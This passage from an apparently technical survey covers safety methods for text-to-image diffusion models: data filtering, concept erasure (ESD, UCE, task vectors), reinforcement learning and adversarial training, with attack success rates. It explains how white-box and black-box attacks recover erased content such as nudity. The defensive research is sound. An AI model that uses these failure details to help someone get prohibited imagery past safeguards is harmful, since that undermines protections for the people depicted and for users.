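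Meng and colleagues replaced the sketch with a written safety condition, such as an instruction to put clothes on the person in the image, because a sketch can show an object's outline but can't represent the concept "safe". A language model judges each prompt and writes the instruction. Another small network then combines the instruction with the noisy latent and passes the result to the branch.

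The training data pairs unsafe prompts with safe images. A language model rewrote each unsafe prompt to make it safe, an image generator produced an image from the rewrite, and classifiers filtered the results. The branch then learned to predict noise on these pairs. Training on benign prompts with their own images taught it to leave images for other requests unchanged.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a branch combining patches for several kinds of content reduced the share of unsafe images on I2P from 27 to 7 percent. Against the automated search attack, the share fell from 55 to 9 percent. On Ring-A-Bell, it fell from 81 to 6 percent for nudity, but only from 96 to 24 percent for violence. The nudity branch alone had almost no effect on quality, with an FID of 24.9 against 25.2 for the original model. The combined branch had an FID of 26.2, and its CLIP score was 0.7 lower.

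A developer can attach the same branch to related models without retraining. Across six models derived from Stable Diffusion, the nudity branch removed 77 percent of nude content on average, but the results were uneven. On one of these models, Deliberate v3, 28 percent of the images from a set of explicit prompts still contained nudity, down from 74 percent. A branch built from one network's encoding layers won't fit a transformer such as FLUX.2-dev.

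The written condition may be a weak point. Meng and colleagues explain how a language model writes it for training, but not what writes it when a user submits a prompt. If the same language model does, it could fail to write an instruction for an adversarial prompt that looks harmless, and the system would have the same gap between filter and generator as a prompt check. An operator could avoid this by applying a fixed condition to every request, at the risk of more changes to benign images. Meng and colleagues don't report generation times, but running a second set of encoding layers at every step must add noticeable time.

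### Steering away from a set of prohibited images

The methods described so far identify prohibited content with words or a trained network. In 2025, Kim and colleagues introduced a safe denoiser that instead uses a collection of example images and requires no training. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts the idea to text generation and states its underlying definitions.

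Many clean images could have led to the same noisy latent. A denoiser trained on squared error should, ideally, guess their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Now divide the training images into a large safe set and a small prohibited one. Let w be the probability that the current noisy latent came from a prohibited image. The ordinary guess is then a mixture:

ordinary guess = (1 − w) × safe guess + w × prohibited guess

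Solving for the safe guess gives:

safe guess = ordinary guess − w / (1 − w) × (prohibited guess − ordinary guess)

If w is 0.2, an ordinary guess of 0.5 and a prohibited guess of 0.9 at the same position give a safe guess of 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.4. If w is zero, the correction disappears. The formula thus has a built-in gate, which makes a safe denoiser a conditional control that depends on the emerging image rather than the prompt. The derivation doesn't use the prompt, so the method also works without one.

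The system can compute the prohibited guess by averaging the stored examples, giving the most weight to those that are most likely to turn into the current latent when mixed with noise. The factor w / (1 − w) is harder to compute because, as *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out, its denominator requires a sum at every step over all the safe data, which is most of the training set. A practical system has to approximate the factor, so the guarantee that the result is the true safe prediction no longer holds exactly.

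The *Decoupled Safety Control* experiments included Safety-Guided Flow, a successor of the safe denoiser. Adding it to SLD reduced attack success on the MMA-Diffusion prompts from 88.1 to 29.7 percent, and adding it to SAFREE reduced it from 60.1 to 42.3 percent. The paper's own method, DSC, reduced it to about 17 percent with either one. Safety-Guided Flow added 0.24 seconds per image to SAFREE. On benign captions, it improved SAFREE's FID from 25.3 to 23.7 but made SLD's slightly worse, at 36.8. These tests all used prompts and a second safeguard, so they don't measure the case where a safe denoiser has its clearest advantage.

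Its protection also depends on which examples it has. Prohibited content that looks unlike all of them produces a small w and little correction, and late in denoising, when little noise remains, only very similar examples carry any weight. An operator may also have no lawful way to keep a collection of some material, especially sexual images of children. A method that uses words or a classifier avoids storing such images on the service, although training the classifier may still have required them.

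### Timing, false scores and collateral damage

A control that inspects the image during denoising can only work once the image has recognisable content, and the papers seem to disagree about when that happens. Tan and colleagues found that a famous face was already recognisable at step 10 of 50, and that CLIP and a vision-language model could tell unsafe prompts from safe ones at an early stage. Zhang and colleagues found that SafeCtrl located objects poorly until roughly the last fifth of the noise schedule. Dhoot and colleagues estimated that coherent structure appears 70 to 80 percent of the way through.

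This is probably because judging whether an image contains nudity takes less detail than outlining where it is. Steering the whole image can therefore start early in denoising, but repairing a region has to wait until more detail has formed.

By the late steps of denoising, the composition has settled, so a late correction can cover a body but may not change a scene whose whole arrangement violates the policy. SLD's warm-up period has the same effect by design. Repairs made too early, however, may not last. Dhoot and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev and similar models partly overwrote them, leaving blurred or incoherent patches.

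These methods can also fail when the safety score is wrong, because the system then corrects the wrong thing or nothing at all. GuardPaint repairs an image only after its auditor flags it. The auditor was 88 percent accurate overall but missed 22 percent of the nude images in its test set. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the auditor could try to keep its score low, and they leave this threat open.

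Methods that follow a classifier's gradient may also improve the score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes instead of removing the content. To detect this, researchers need to have a different classifier or people judge the finished images. Human review can also identify safe images that were wrongly labelled unsafe. In one of Meng and colleagues' attack tests, automated judges labelled 9 percent of Safe-Control's images and 3 percent of SLD's as unsafe, but a manual check found no unsafe images from either.

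Local repair limits damage to nearby content only if the mask covers the right region. Dhoot and colleagues report that unusual lighting, stylised art and crowded scenes can make the mask cover harmless surroundings or miss part of the violation. GuardPaint's mask also starts from the riskiest 15 percent of the auditor's map, regardless of the size of the prohibited area, so the first mask may be much too small for a figure that fills the frame.

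Some violations have no region to repair. The auditor has only three labels (safe, nudity and violence), and Dhoot and colleagues note that a demeaning stereotype would never trigger it. Repainting is also poorly suited to violations that depend on facts not visible in the image, such as consent.

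## Removing content from the model's weights

Users can run a released model without any of the controls on denoising, so its developer has to remove prohibited content from the weights, either by filtering the training data or by editing the model after training. Using filtering to fix a problem discovered after training requires expensive retraining, while the fastest edits take less than a minute.

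### What data filtering achieves

Stable Diffusion 2.0, from 2022, was an early attempt at large-scale filtering. Its developer removed explicit images from the training data and trained a new model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran it on the I2P prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 from version 1.4. The two versions also differed in other ways, and training the model several more times to isolate the effect of the data would have cost far too much.

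Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment on a smaller scale in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch several times, changing only the data. The original dataset had 7.94 million AI-generated images, and a classifier flagged 1.2 percent of them as unsafe in categories such as violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. The researchers removed every flagged image from one version and repeated the flagged images in others until these made up 5 or 9.6 percent of the total.

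| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, benign prompts | Unsafe outputs, unsafe prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% (original data) | 0.9% | 22.8% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 27.7 |

Filtering made no difference to benign prompts, which almost never led to unsafe images, and it had no measurable effect on FID or the CLIP score. On unsafe prompts, it cut the rate of unsafe images from 22.8 to 18.3 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. (The paper's figure of 35 percent uses the collection with 5 percent unsafe images as its baseline.) Many of the unsafe prompts, which Friedrich and colleagues call adversarial, came from sites where ordinary users share their work. Nobody had tuned the prompts against these models, so a determined attacker could probably produce unsafe images more often.

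The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million raised the overall rate of unsafe outputs from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. The kind of content also mattered. Weapons made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point difference between the original and filtered data, while nudity made up 27.9 percent and accounted for 1.8 points. Hateful and self-harm images showed no consistent relation to the data. A plausible reason, given in the paper, is that a model has to be trained on nudity to draw it well, whereas a scene can be hateful because of how it combines ordinary things.

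That would also help explain why the filtered model still produced so many unsafe images. The researchers first suspected that their classifier had missed some, so they rebuilt the training set using only images that four different classifiers all labeled safe. The overall rate fell only from 16.6 to 13.6 percent. Training on filtered photographs from the web instead of AI-generated pictures raised it to 23.1 percent. The text encoder, which other people had trained on other data, accounted for some of the remainder. The filtered model's rate was 14.7 percent with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 9.6 percent with SafeCLIP, a version retrained to be safer. Most of what was left seems to come from the denoiser's ability to assemble unsafe scenes from safe parts. Pham and colleagues anticipated this in 2024. They argued that an "innocent" model, one that behaves as if it had never seen an unsafe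 example, might still be unsafe if it had learned what "safe for work" meant and how to negate it.

The benefit of filtering also shrinks with later training, even when the new data is harmless. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe. The filtered model's rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. It remained safer than the models trained on more unsafe data, but the gap between it and the worst one narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The researchers think fine-tuning makes a model more capable and its images more realistic, including images of unsafe scenes. Anyone who fine-tunes a released model to get nicer pictures could unintentionally make it less safe.

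The same effect may explain a trend they found among 17 downloadable models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while self-harm rose steeply, which would make sense if developers have mostly filtered sexual content.

### Filtering one part of a forbidden combination

Some absolute rules forbid combining things that the policy allows separately. Sexual images of children are the most serious case. A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content might combine them even if it was never trained on an abusive image, so child-safety organisations recommend removing all pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content.

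Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested this recommendation in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), using a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the forbidden combination. They compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best detected 94 percent of these images, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. They then trained models on filtered data and had people judge the outputs.

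With black-box access, getting the substitute image took only a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model. With white-box access, further training removed the protection, even when the filtering had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues propose a demanding but sensible standard, which filtering failed to meet in both situations. Getting the image from a hosted model should take a very large number of attempts, and restoring the concept in released weights should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

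Filtering out children also affected permitted images: playgrounds became harder to generate, and pictures of women and mothers changed. These side effects are consistent with the finding that filtering doesn't worsen FID. Friedrich and colleagues removed a small amount of unsafe material and measured averages over everyday captions, whereas removing children takes away a common and mostly innocent subject. Losing playgrounds would hardly change an average over thousands of captions. In a more extreme case, researchers couldn't get an older model trained without any pictures of people to draw people at all, whether the request was harmful or benign.

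### ESD

Editing a trained model avoids the expense of retraining it. Xie and colleagues distinguish this kind of concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, usually for privacy.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced, needs only the concept's name and no images. It aims to change the distribution of images as follows:

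new probability of an image ∝ original probability / (probability that it shows the concept)^η

The strength η is usually 1. Tan and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting during denoising, but ESD builds it into the weights. By the Bayes' theorem argument behind classifier-free guidance, the formula translates into a target for the denoiser:

target = prompt-free prediction − η × (prompted prediction − prompt-free prediction)

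The developer freezes one copy of the original model and trains a second copy. At each training step, the second copy produces a partly denoised image from the concept's name. The frozen copy makes two predictions for that image, one with the name and one with an empty prompt, and these determine the target. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and the second copy's prediction given the name.

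Suppose the prediction at some position is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, the same value classifier-free guidance would give with a scale of −1. If the edited model learns this target exactly and its prompt-free prediction stays at 0.2, ordinary guidance with a scale of 4 pushes the image away from the concept, giving 0.2 + 4 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −1.0. In the original model, the same guidance would strengthen the concept, giving 0.2 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.4.

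The result depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and hardly affected other artists. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a visual feature whether or not the prompt mentions it. It also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reports that NudeNet made 646 detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for the I2P prompts, 312 after ESD-x and 121 after ESD-u.

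Both versions still depend on the name, because training computes the penalty only for that input. Suppression can spread to other inputs because they share the same weights, and it spreads further with ESD-u, but the training doesn't control this. The later search that recovered Van Gogh's style from an ESD model refuted the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that even someone with the weights could not circumvent ESD.

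*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by representing each concept with a varied set of prompts instead of one name, so training covers more inputs. Inputs unlike any of those prompts still have only indirect protection.

### UCE

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, observed that the prompt affects the picture through the matrices that turn each text vector into a key and a value for cross-attention. UCE calculates replacements for these matrices directly.

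For each concept to erase, the developer picks a substitute, such as "art" for a painter's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The developer also lists concepts to preserve. If c is the text vector of a concept and c* that of its substitute, the new matrix W is the one that minimises

sum over erased concepts of |W c − W_old c*|² + sum over preserved concepts of |W c − W_old c|²

The first sum makes an erased concept produce the output of its substitute, and the second keeps the preserved concepts as they were. Since the outputs are linear in W, the minimum has an exact formula:

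W = (Σ_erased W_old c* cᵀ + Σ_preserved W_old c cᵀ) × (Σ_erased c cᵀ + Σ_preserved c cᵀ)⁻¹

cᵀ is the vector c written as a row, so c cᵀ is a square table of products. *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE with repeated updates that leave many of the matrix entries at zero. It includes a further term that discourages changes to W in general and guarantees that the inverse exists.

A small example shows why this edit also depends on the name. Suppose text vectors have three numbers and W_old is a single row, (2, 3, 5). The painter's name is (1, 0, 0), which gives an output of 2. The substitute "art", which is also on the list to preserve, is (0, 1, 0) and gives 3. If the extra term has little weight, UCE changes the row to almost exactly (3, 3, 5), so the painter's name now gives 3 as well. The last entry stays at 5 because neither vector uses the third number. But the vector (0, 0, 0.4) still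 gives 2, the original output for the painter's name. A real layer has hundreds of outputs, and few inputs would match all of them exactly, but the formula still contains only the vectors on the developer's two lists.

UCE can erase many concepts at once, up to a limit. Gandikota and colleagues erased increasing numbers of artists from Stable Diffusion while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000. Erasing 100 artists raised FID from 14.5 to 15.1 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.1. Erasing 500 raised FID to 72.4 and lowered the CLIP score to 21.1, so the model barely followed its prompts. A company that wanted to block every celebrity who objected could reach that limit quickly.

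The method remains in use as a baseline. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it because it is quick and applies to any generator with linear cross-attention matrices of this kind.

### Conditional and unconditional safety

Pham and colleagues define three measures that make the weakness of name-based edits precise. One of them, marginal safety, is the chance that a prompt drawn from some distribution leads to an unsafe image. It is easy to understand but of little use against attackers, who can change the distribution after the developer has finished the safeguard.

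Conditional safety is the highest chance of an unsafe image over a list C of known prompts:

conditional safety = maximum over prompts p in C of P(unsafe image from p)

If the list has three prompts, with chances of 1, 2 and 5 percent of producing the unwanted content, the conditional safety is 5 percent, the highest of the three. Lower is better. Most erasure methods in effect optimise this measure, often with a list that contains only the concept's name. The measure doesn't cover prompts outside the list, so a model with a perfect score may still produce the content when given one of them.

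Unconditional safety replaces the list with all inputs up to some level of complexity L, such as the length of the prompt or the precision of the numbers in an embedding. It is the lowest level at which an attacker could succeed:

unconditional safety = smallest L at which some input has P(unsafe image) > ε

Here ε is the highest chance the developer will tolerate. Suppose it is 10 percent, and the most dangerous inputs at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 have chances of 1, 4, 8 and 30 percent. The unconditional safety is then 5, and this time higher is better. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe against every input. Pham and colleagues suspect that for some models a long enough prompt will always work, so they limit the complexity.

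Both criteria describe a model's behavior, whereas conditional and unconditional controls are kinds of safeguards. A gate that made no errors would perform perfectly well on unconditional safety.

### Task vectors

An edit that aims at unconditional safety can't take its target from a name. The task-vector method that Pham and colleagues adapted takes it from pictures instead, about 30 images of the concept with an empty caption. The task vector τ is the change in the weights after fine-tuning on them, and the edit goes the opposite way:

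τ = fine-tuned weights − original weights

edited weights = original weights − α × τ

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. With a strength α of 2, the edited weight is 0.50 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.44.

This calculation does not use the concept's name. Every prompt, however it is worded, affects the image through the denoiser's weights, and subtracting τ changes those weights for all prompts. That is a reason to expect broader protection, but it doesn't prove that no input can still produce the concept. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands the weights of neural networks well enough to predict when the subtraction will work. In their white-box test on ten objects, attackers recovered the erased object in about 60 percent of images after ESD or UCE and in 0.2 percent after a task-vector edit. However, the object still appeared in 10.8 percent of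 images from the task-vector-edited models when the prompt simply named it.

Unlike the name-based edits, this method requires the developer to have images of the prohibited content and to deliberately create a model that produces it. This is harmless for garbage trucks, but it rules out applying the method directly to sexual images of children.

### The digit experiment

Measuring unconditional safety means checking every input at a given level of complexity, which is only possible for a very small model. Pham and colleagues built one that takes a list of eight numbers as its "prompt" and draws handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They tried to erase the digit 0 in two ways. For the input-dependent edit, they fine-tuned the model to draw one of the other nine digits whenever it received the prompt for 0. For the other edit, they subtracted a task vector made from images of 0.

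Both edits worked when tested with the ordinary prompt for 0. A classifier recognised a 0 in 98.2 percent of the original model's images, 1.4 percent after fine-tuning and 0.4 percent after the task-vector edit. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 98.1 to 97.3 percent in both cases. The two edits performed almost equally well by the standard of conditional safety, with only this prompt on the list.

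The researchers then checked a grid of inputs. At level L, each of the eight numbers can take L evenly spaced values, which gives L⁸ inputs, or 390,625 at level 5. For each model, they recorded the highest chance of drawing a 0 at each level. By level 5, some inputs made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability. The task-vector model's highest chance was lower at every level they examined. It was also the only one of the three models with a meaningful limit on that chance from level 5 upwards.

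This supports what the search for Van Gogh's style suggested about name-based edits, but it can't show how safe a large model is. The prompt embedding of Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 59,136 numbers. Even if each could take only two values, the number of possible inputs would have about 17,800 digits. Typed prompts can produce only some of these inputs, but still far too many to check.

Even in the small model, the search covers only the points on the grid. An input between them could still produce a 0, and a finer grid doesn't necessarily include the points of a coarser one. The digit 0 is also an unusually simple target, since a classifier can recognise it reliably and it isn't a combination of other things the model must still be able to generate. Nudity, by contrast, shares most of its features with permitted pictures of people. The fine-tuning in this experiment stands in for name-based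 editing in general, so its failure rate doesn't apply to ESD or UCE.

### Choosing the strength of a task vector

With a large model, the developer has to choose α, which sets how much of the task vector to subtract, without being able to check every input. If α is too small, the model stops generating the concept when prompted by name but can still generate it from other inputs. Pham and colleagues found that at a moderate α, the edited model no longer produced Van Gogh's style when prompted with his name, but a white-box attack still recovered it.

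Diverse Inversion provides a varied set of test inputs. It finds 100 embeddings that all lead the original model to draw the concept. It spreads them evenly across five ranges of similarity to the concept's name and keeps them from being too similar to one another. To test a value of α, the developer generates an image from each embedding and from the name, then uses CLIP to measure how closely each image matches the name. The Erasure Score is the highest of these matches, because an attacker needs only one input that still produces the concept.

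The developer raises α until the score is low enough, while checking that the model can still draw six unrelated subjects. In an example with Van Gogh, the researchers set the upper limit for the score at 0.24. With fewer than five embeddings in the test set, a weak edit met that limit but did not stop the attack. With a larger set, they had to choose a stronger edit, which withstood the attack.

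These embeddings determine the edit's strength and which layers it changes, but they don't otherwise shape it. Pham and colleagues concede this dependence. They also find the embeddings using the original model, whereas a real attacker would search the edited one. They justify this on the grounds that adversarial inputs tend to transfer between the two, and they ran separate attacks on the edited models as a check.

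A notable drawback, according to Pham and colleagues, is that robustness requires a much higher strength, α, which can harm the model's ability to draw things unrelated to the erased concept. Leaving some layers unedited reduced the harm, though the best layers to leave unedited varied by concept. They expect significant deterioration when many concepts are erased, and had no solution for it. Testing on six unrelated subjects is also a narrow check on a model that can draw almost anything.

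*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) offers an explanation for the damage, based on two ways an edit can work. ESD mainly steers the model away from a concept and towards the varied images it would draw without a prompt. Task vectors degrade the concept itself, so the model draws something similar instead, and this tends to affect unrelated concepts more. The distinction isn't strict, because the task-vector models behaved differently under different kinds of test.

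### SafeDiffusion-R1

Reinforcement learning can also change the weights, by rewarding the model for the images it generates during training. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses it to erase concepts from flow-matching models, the family that includes FLUX.2-dev. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar et al.) applies it to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a reward that changes when the prompt is unsafe.

The reward comes from a model similar to CLIP, which turns texts and images into vectors of length 1 and compares them. Before training, the researchers average the vectors of some safe descriptions and of some unsafe ones. The direction from the unsafe average to the safe one is the safety direction, v. During training, the reward for an image depends on which side of this direction the prompt's vector t falls:

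if t · v ≥ 0, reward = image · t

if t · v < 0, reward = image · t′, where t′ is t + αv rescaled to length 1

The model receives a higher reward for closely following a safe prompt or, if the prompt is unsafe, for following a version of it shifted in the safe direction. The steering strength α, which is unrelated to the α of a task vector, is 0.5.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and v is (0, 1). An unsafe prompt has the vector t = (0.8, −0.6), so t · v is −0.6 and steering applies. Steering adds 0.5 to the second number and rescales the result to about (0.99, −0.12). The reward is then 0.87 for an image that matches the original prompt exactly and 0.99 for a milder image with the vector (1, 0). Without steering, the rewards would be 1 and 0.8, so steering reverses which image gets the higher reward.

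The training procedure, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several images for each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If the two images in the example formed a group, the exact match would have an advantage of −1 and the milder image +1. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much the model can change. Comparing images only within a group stops prompts with extreme rewards from dominating the training.

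The test of whether t · v is negative is a gate, but it exists only during training. The finished model contains no such test, and its weights serve every request. A user can't switch the gate off, and neither can an operator whose policy allows medical nudity. Mistakes in the gate also become part of the model. If the reward model places an unsafe prompt on the safe side, training rewards the images that match it. (The step-by-step algorithm in the paper omits the gate and steers every prompt, so it is not entirely clear which version the experiments used.)

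In their abstract, Kumar and colleagues combine results from two models. They report that nudity detections on I2P fell from 646 to 15 and that the share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9 to 18.07 percent. The main version reached 18.07 percent but had 31 nudity detections. The variant with 15 detections uses only unsafe descriptions, and 33.43 percent of its images were inappropriate. The main version's result is still good, particularly since the improvement extended to violence and self-harm even though most of its unsafe training prompts concerned nudity.

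The effect on image quality depends on the measure. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 42.1 to 47.8 percent. But the training data included more than 7,100 prompts of the same type, and training on nudity prompts alone raised accuracy only to 44.1 percent. On COCO captions, the CLIP score hardly changed, while FID rose from 37.4 to 52.3, compared with 40.7 for ESD and 37.4 for UCE in the same test. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to training on the model's own images, which differ from COCO's photographs, and think FID measures that difference more than visible quality.

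The main experiments don't include prompts that an attacker optimised against the finished model, so the low rates on I2P show only that the training generalises to new requests. Other methods include adversarial inputs in training for this reason.

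## Training concept removal against adversarial inputs

Adversarial training extends concept removal beyond known prompts by searching, during training, for inputs that still produce the concept and removing it for them too. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, and most of its use in concept erasure dates from 2024 onwards. It usually takes more computing time than a simple edit, and it can remove the concept only for inputs the search finds.

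### The two-level problem

Adversarial erasure alternates between two tasks. An inner search looks for an input that makes the current model produce the concept, and an outer update changes the weights to remove the concept for that input. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the problem like this:

inner search: find the embedding c that minimises recovery loss(c, current weights)

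outer update: find the weights that minimise removal loss(weights, c)

The removal loss normally includes a term that preserves other content, because otherwise a model that can't generate anything would minimize the loss. Training alternates between searching for adversarial inputs and updating the model to resist them, because an input that failed before an update may work after it.

To compute the recovery loss, the developer takes an image of the concept, mixes known noise into its latent, and has the edited model predict the noise with c as its text input:

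recovery loss = average of |real noise − noise predicted with c|²

The average covers different noise samples and noise levels. A denoiser predicts noise best when the text fits the image, so a low loss means the model still connects c with the concept. Suppose the concept is a church and the real noise at one position is 0.5. If the edited model predicts 0.1 when given the word "church", the squared error is 0.16. If it predicts 0.45 when given another embedding, the squared error is 0.0025, so that embedding probably still produces churches.

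The removal loss covers only the inputs that the search finds, so any protection for other inputs is indirect, as it is with ESD. Each method searches only one family of inputs, such as typed prompts, embeddings of invented words, or whole prompt embeddings. A search over embeddings covers typed prompts in principle, because every prompt has an embedding, but it returns only a few points from an enormous space. None of these searches covers attacks that don't use text.

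### AdvUnlearn, Receler, RECE and STEREO

Four methods from 2024 and 2025 set the pattern for later work, and each changes a different part of the model or changes it differently:

- AdvUnlearn uses ESD's training objective but replaces the concept's name with an adversarial prompt. It usually trains the text encoder, though it can also train the denoiser.
- Receler trains lightweight "erasers" for the denoiser.
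- RECE calculates new cross-attention matrices with a formula, as UCE does, and includes adversarial embeddings in the calculation.
- STEREO alternates between searching for a new embedding and updating the denoiser.

Yin and colleagues compared how well these methods and their own, S-GRACE, remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates for two white-box attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiff, and for the black-box prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The rates are based on NudeNet's classification of one image per prompt. Some figures for the older methods come from earlier papers that used the same settings.

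| Method | Part changed | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | FID | CLIP score | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.1 | 31.3 | – |
| ESD | Denoiser | 75.0% | 26.1% | 80.0% | 14.4 | 30.1 | 40 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 19.7% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 15.0 | 29.3 | 1,170 |
| Receler | Denoiser | 31.2% | 1.1% | 42.3% | 14.1 | 31.0 | 90 |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 64.8% | 13.4% | 65.5% | 14.5 | 31.0 | Under 1 |
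| STEREO | Denoiser | 29.6% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 15.7 | 30.2 | 40 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 14.8% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 15.0 | 29.4 | 4 |

AdvUnlearn took nearly 20 hours to train, including about 16 for the inner search. RECE took seconds but gave little protection against the white-box attacks.

Results from another white-box attack, which learns a new embedding for the concept, show that robustness depends heavily on the kind of inputs used in training. The attack succeeded only 5.6 percent of the time against STEREO, which trains on such embeddings, compared with 57.8 percent against AdvUnlearn. But UnlearnDiff succeeded more often against STEREO than against AdvUnlearn.

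### Guiding the inner search

Yin and colleagues attribute the long training times to averaging the recovery loss over noise samples. The search computes this loss at every step, and each sample requires a pass through the denoiser. Using fewer samples saves time but finds worse embeddings, and if an embedding represents the concept poorly, the outer update removes the wrong thing. In tests on three partly edited models, images made from embeddings found with many samples had an average CLIP similarity of 26.2 to the concept, compared with 23.8 for embeddings found with a single sample.

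S-GRACE uses a single sample and adds a term that keeps the embedding close in meaning to the concept's name:

search loss = recovery loss + λ × (1 − similarity of c to the name)

The similarity is the cosine between the original text encoder's outputs for c and for the name. The added term raised the CLIP similarity of the images from 23.8 to 24.7. But CLIP was used for both the guidance and the measurement, and a separate measure of how closely the images matched those from the many-sample search rose only from 0.606 to 0.614. The effect on the finished model is much better evidence, since UnlearnDiff succeeded 73.9 percent of the time without the term and 12.7 percent with it. Making the term five times stronger raised the rate to 37.3 percent, so λ needs careful tuning.

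The outer update trains the text encoder to reduce this loss:

removal loss = [1 + similarity(new output for c, old output for the name)] + α × [1 − similarity(new output for c, old output for c)] + β × change in the outputs for anchor prompts

The first part pushes the output for c away from the concept. The second keeps it close to its old value, so that the concept turns into something similar instead of something arbitrary. Suppose the old outputs are (1, 0) for the name and (0.8, 0.6) for c, and α is 1.2, as in the experiments. These two parts of the loss then add up to 1.8 if the output for c stays the same and 2.16 if it moves to (−1, 0), the opposite of the output for the name. They add up to only 1.48 if it moves to (0, 1), because this removes what c shared with the name and keeps the rest.

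The third part protects other content. A language model lists terms that often appear alongside the concept but don't refer to it, and the loss penalises any change in the encoder's output for these anchor terms. When Yin and colleagues removed either the second or the third part, the attack success rate fell to zero, but FID rose to about 90 and the CLIP score fell to about 16. The model could no longer draw coherent images, so the zero success rate was not evidence of robustness.

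S-GRACE did much worse on broader concepts. UnlearnDiff succeeded against it 37.6 percent of the time for violence and 73.5 percent for illegal activity. For both, the embeddings from the inner search produced images that matched the concept poorly, which suggests that the failure began in the search, before the update. The learned-embedding attack also succeeded 59.9 percent of the time against S-GRACE's removal of nudity, about the same as against AdvUnlearn.

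### Changing the target and protecting other content

A better search improves the training inputs, but the outer update also needs a target, the prediction that the model should learn to make for those inputs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that a poor choice of target explains much of the weakness of earlier methods. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's predictions changed considerably for "naked" but much less for "sexual" and "erotic".

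AEGIS keeps ESD's formula for the target but puts a learned embedding, c′, in place of the concept's name:

target = prompt-free prediction − η × (original model's prediction with c′ − prompt-free prediction)

It chooses c′ so that the original model's prediction with c′ is close to both the original model's and the edited model's predictions for the name. The target therefore changes as the edited model is trained. Suppose that at one position the prompt-free prediction is 0.2 and the original model predicts 0.5 for the name. At first the edited model also predicts 0.5, so the ideal c′ gives 0.5 and, with η = 1, the target is −0.1, the same as ESD's. Once the edited model's prediction has fallen to 0.1, the ideal c′ gives 0.3, halfway between 0.5 and 0.1, and the target becomes 0.1. A separate search finds an adversarial input, and the outer update trains the edited model to give the target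 prediction for that input.

The equations don't make it obvious why this should work better. Li and colleagues argue that c′ lies near the centre of a group of related words, so moving away from it removes all of them. (One passage in their appendix instead describes c′ as far from the centre, which contradicts the equations.) Their experiments are more convincing. Using the new target in ESD, with no other change, reduced UnlearnDiff's success rate from 76.1 to 26.1 percent. Removing the new target from AEGIS raised the rate from 8.5 to 52.1 percent.

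Many erasure methods train on a set of ordinary prompts or images to preserve the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues point out that a small set can't represent everything the model has learned and may accidentally teach it the erased concept again. AEGIS uses no such data and instead penalises the squared distance between the edited and original weights.

This penalty can conflict with erasure, so AEGIS adjusts it at each step. Let g_e be the gradient of the removal loss and g_r the gradient of the penalty, which is simply the difference between the current and original weights. The update then uses:

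if g_e · g_r ≥ 0, gradient = g_e

if g_e · g_r < 0, gradient = g_e − ω × (g_e · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

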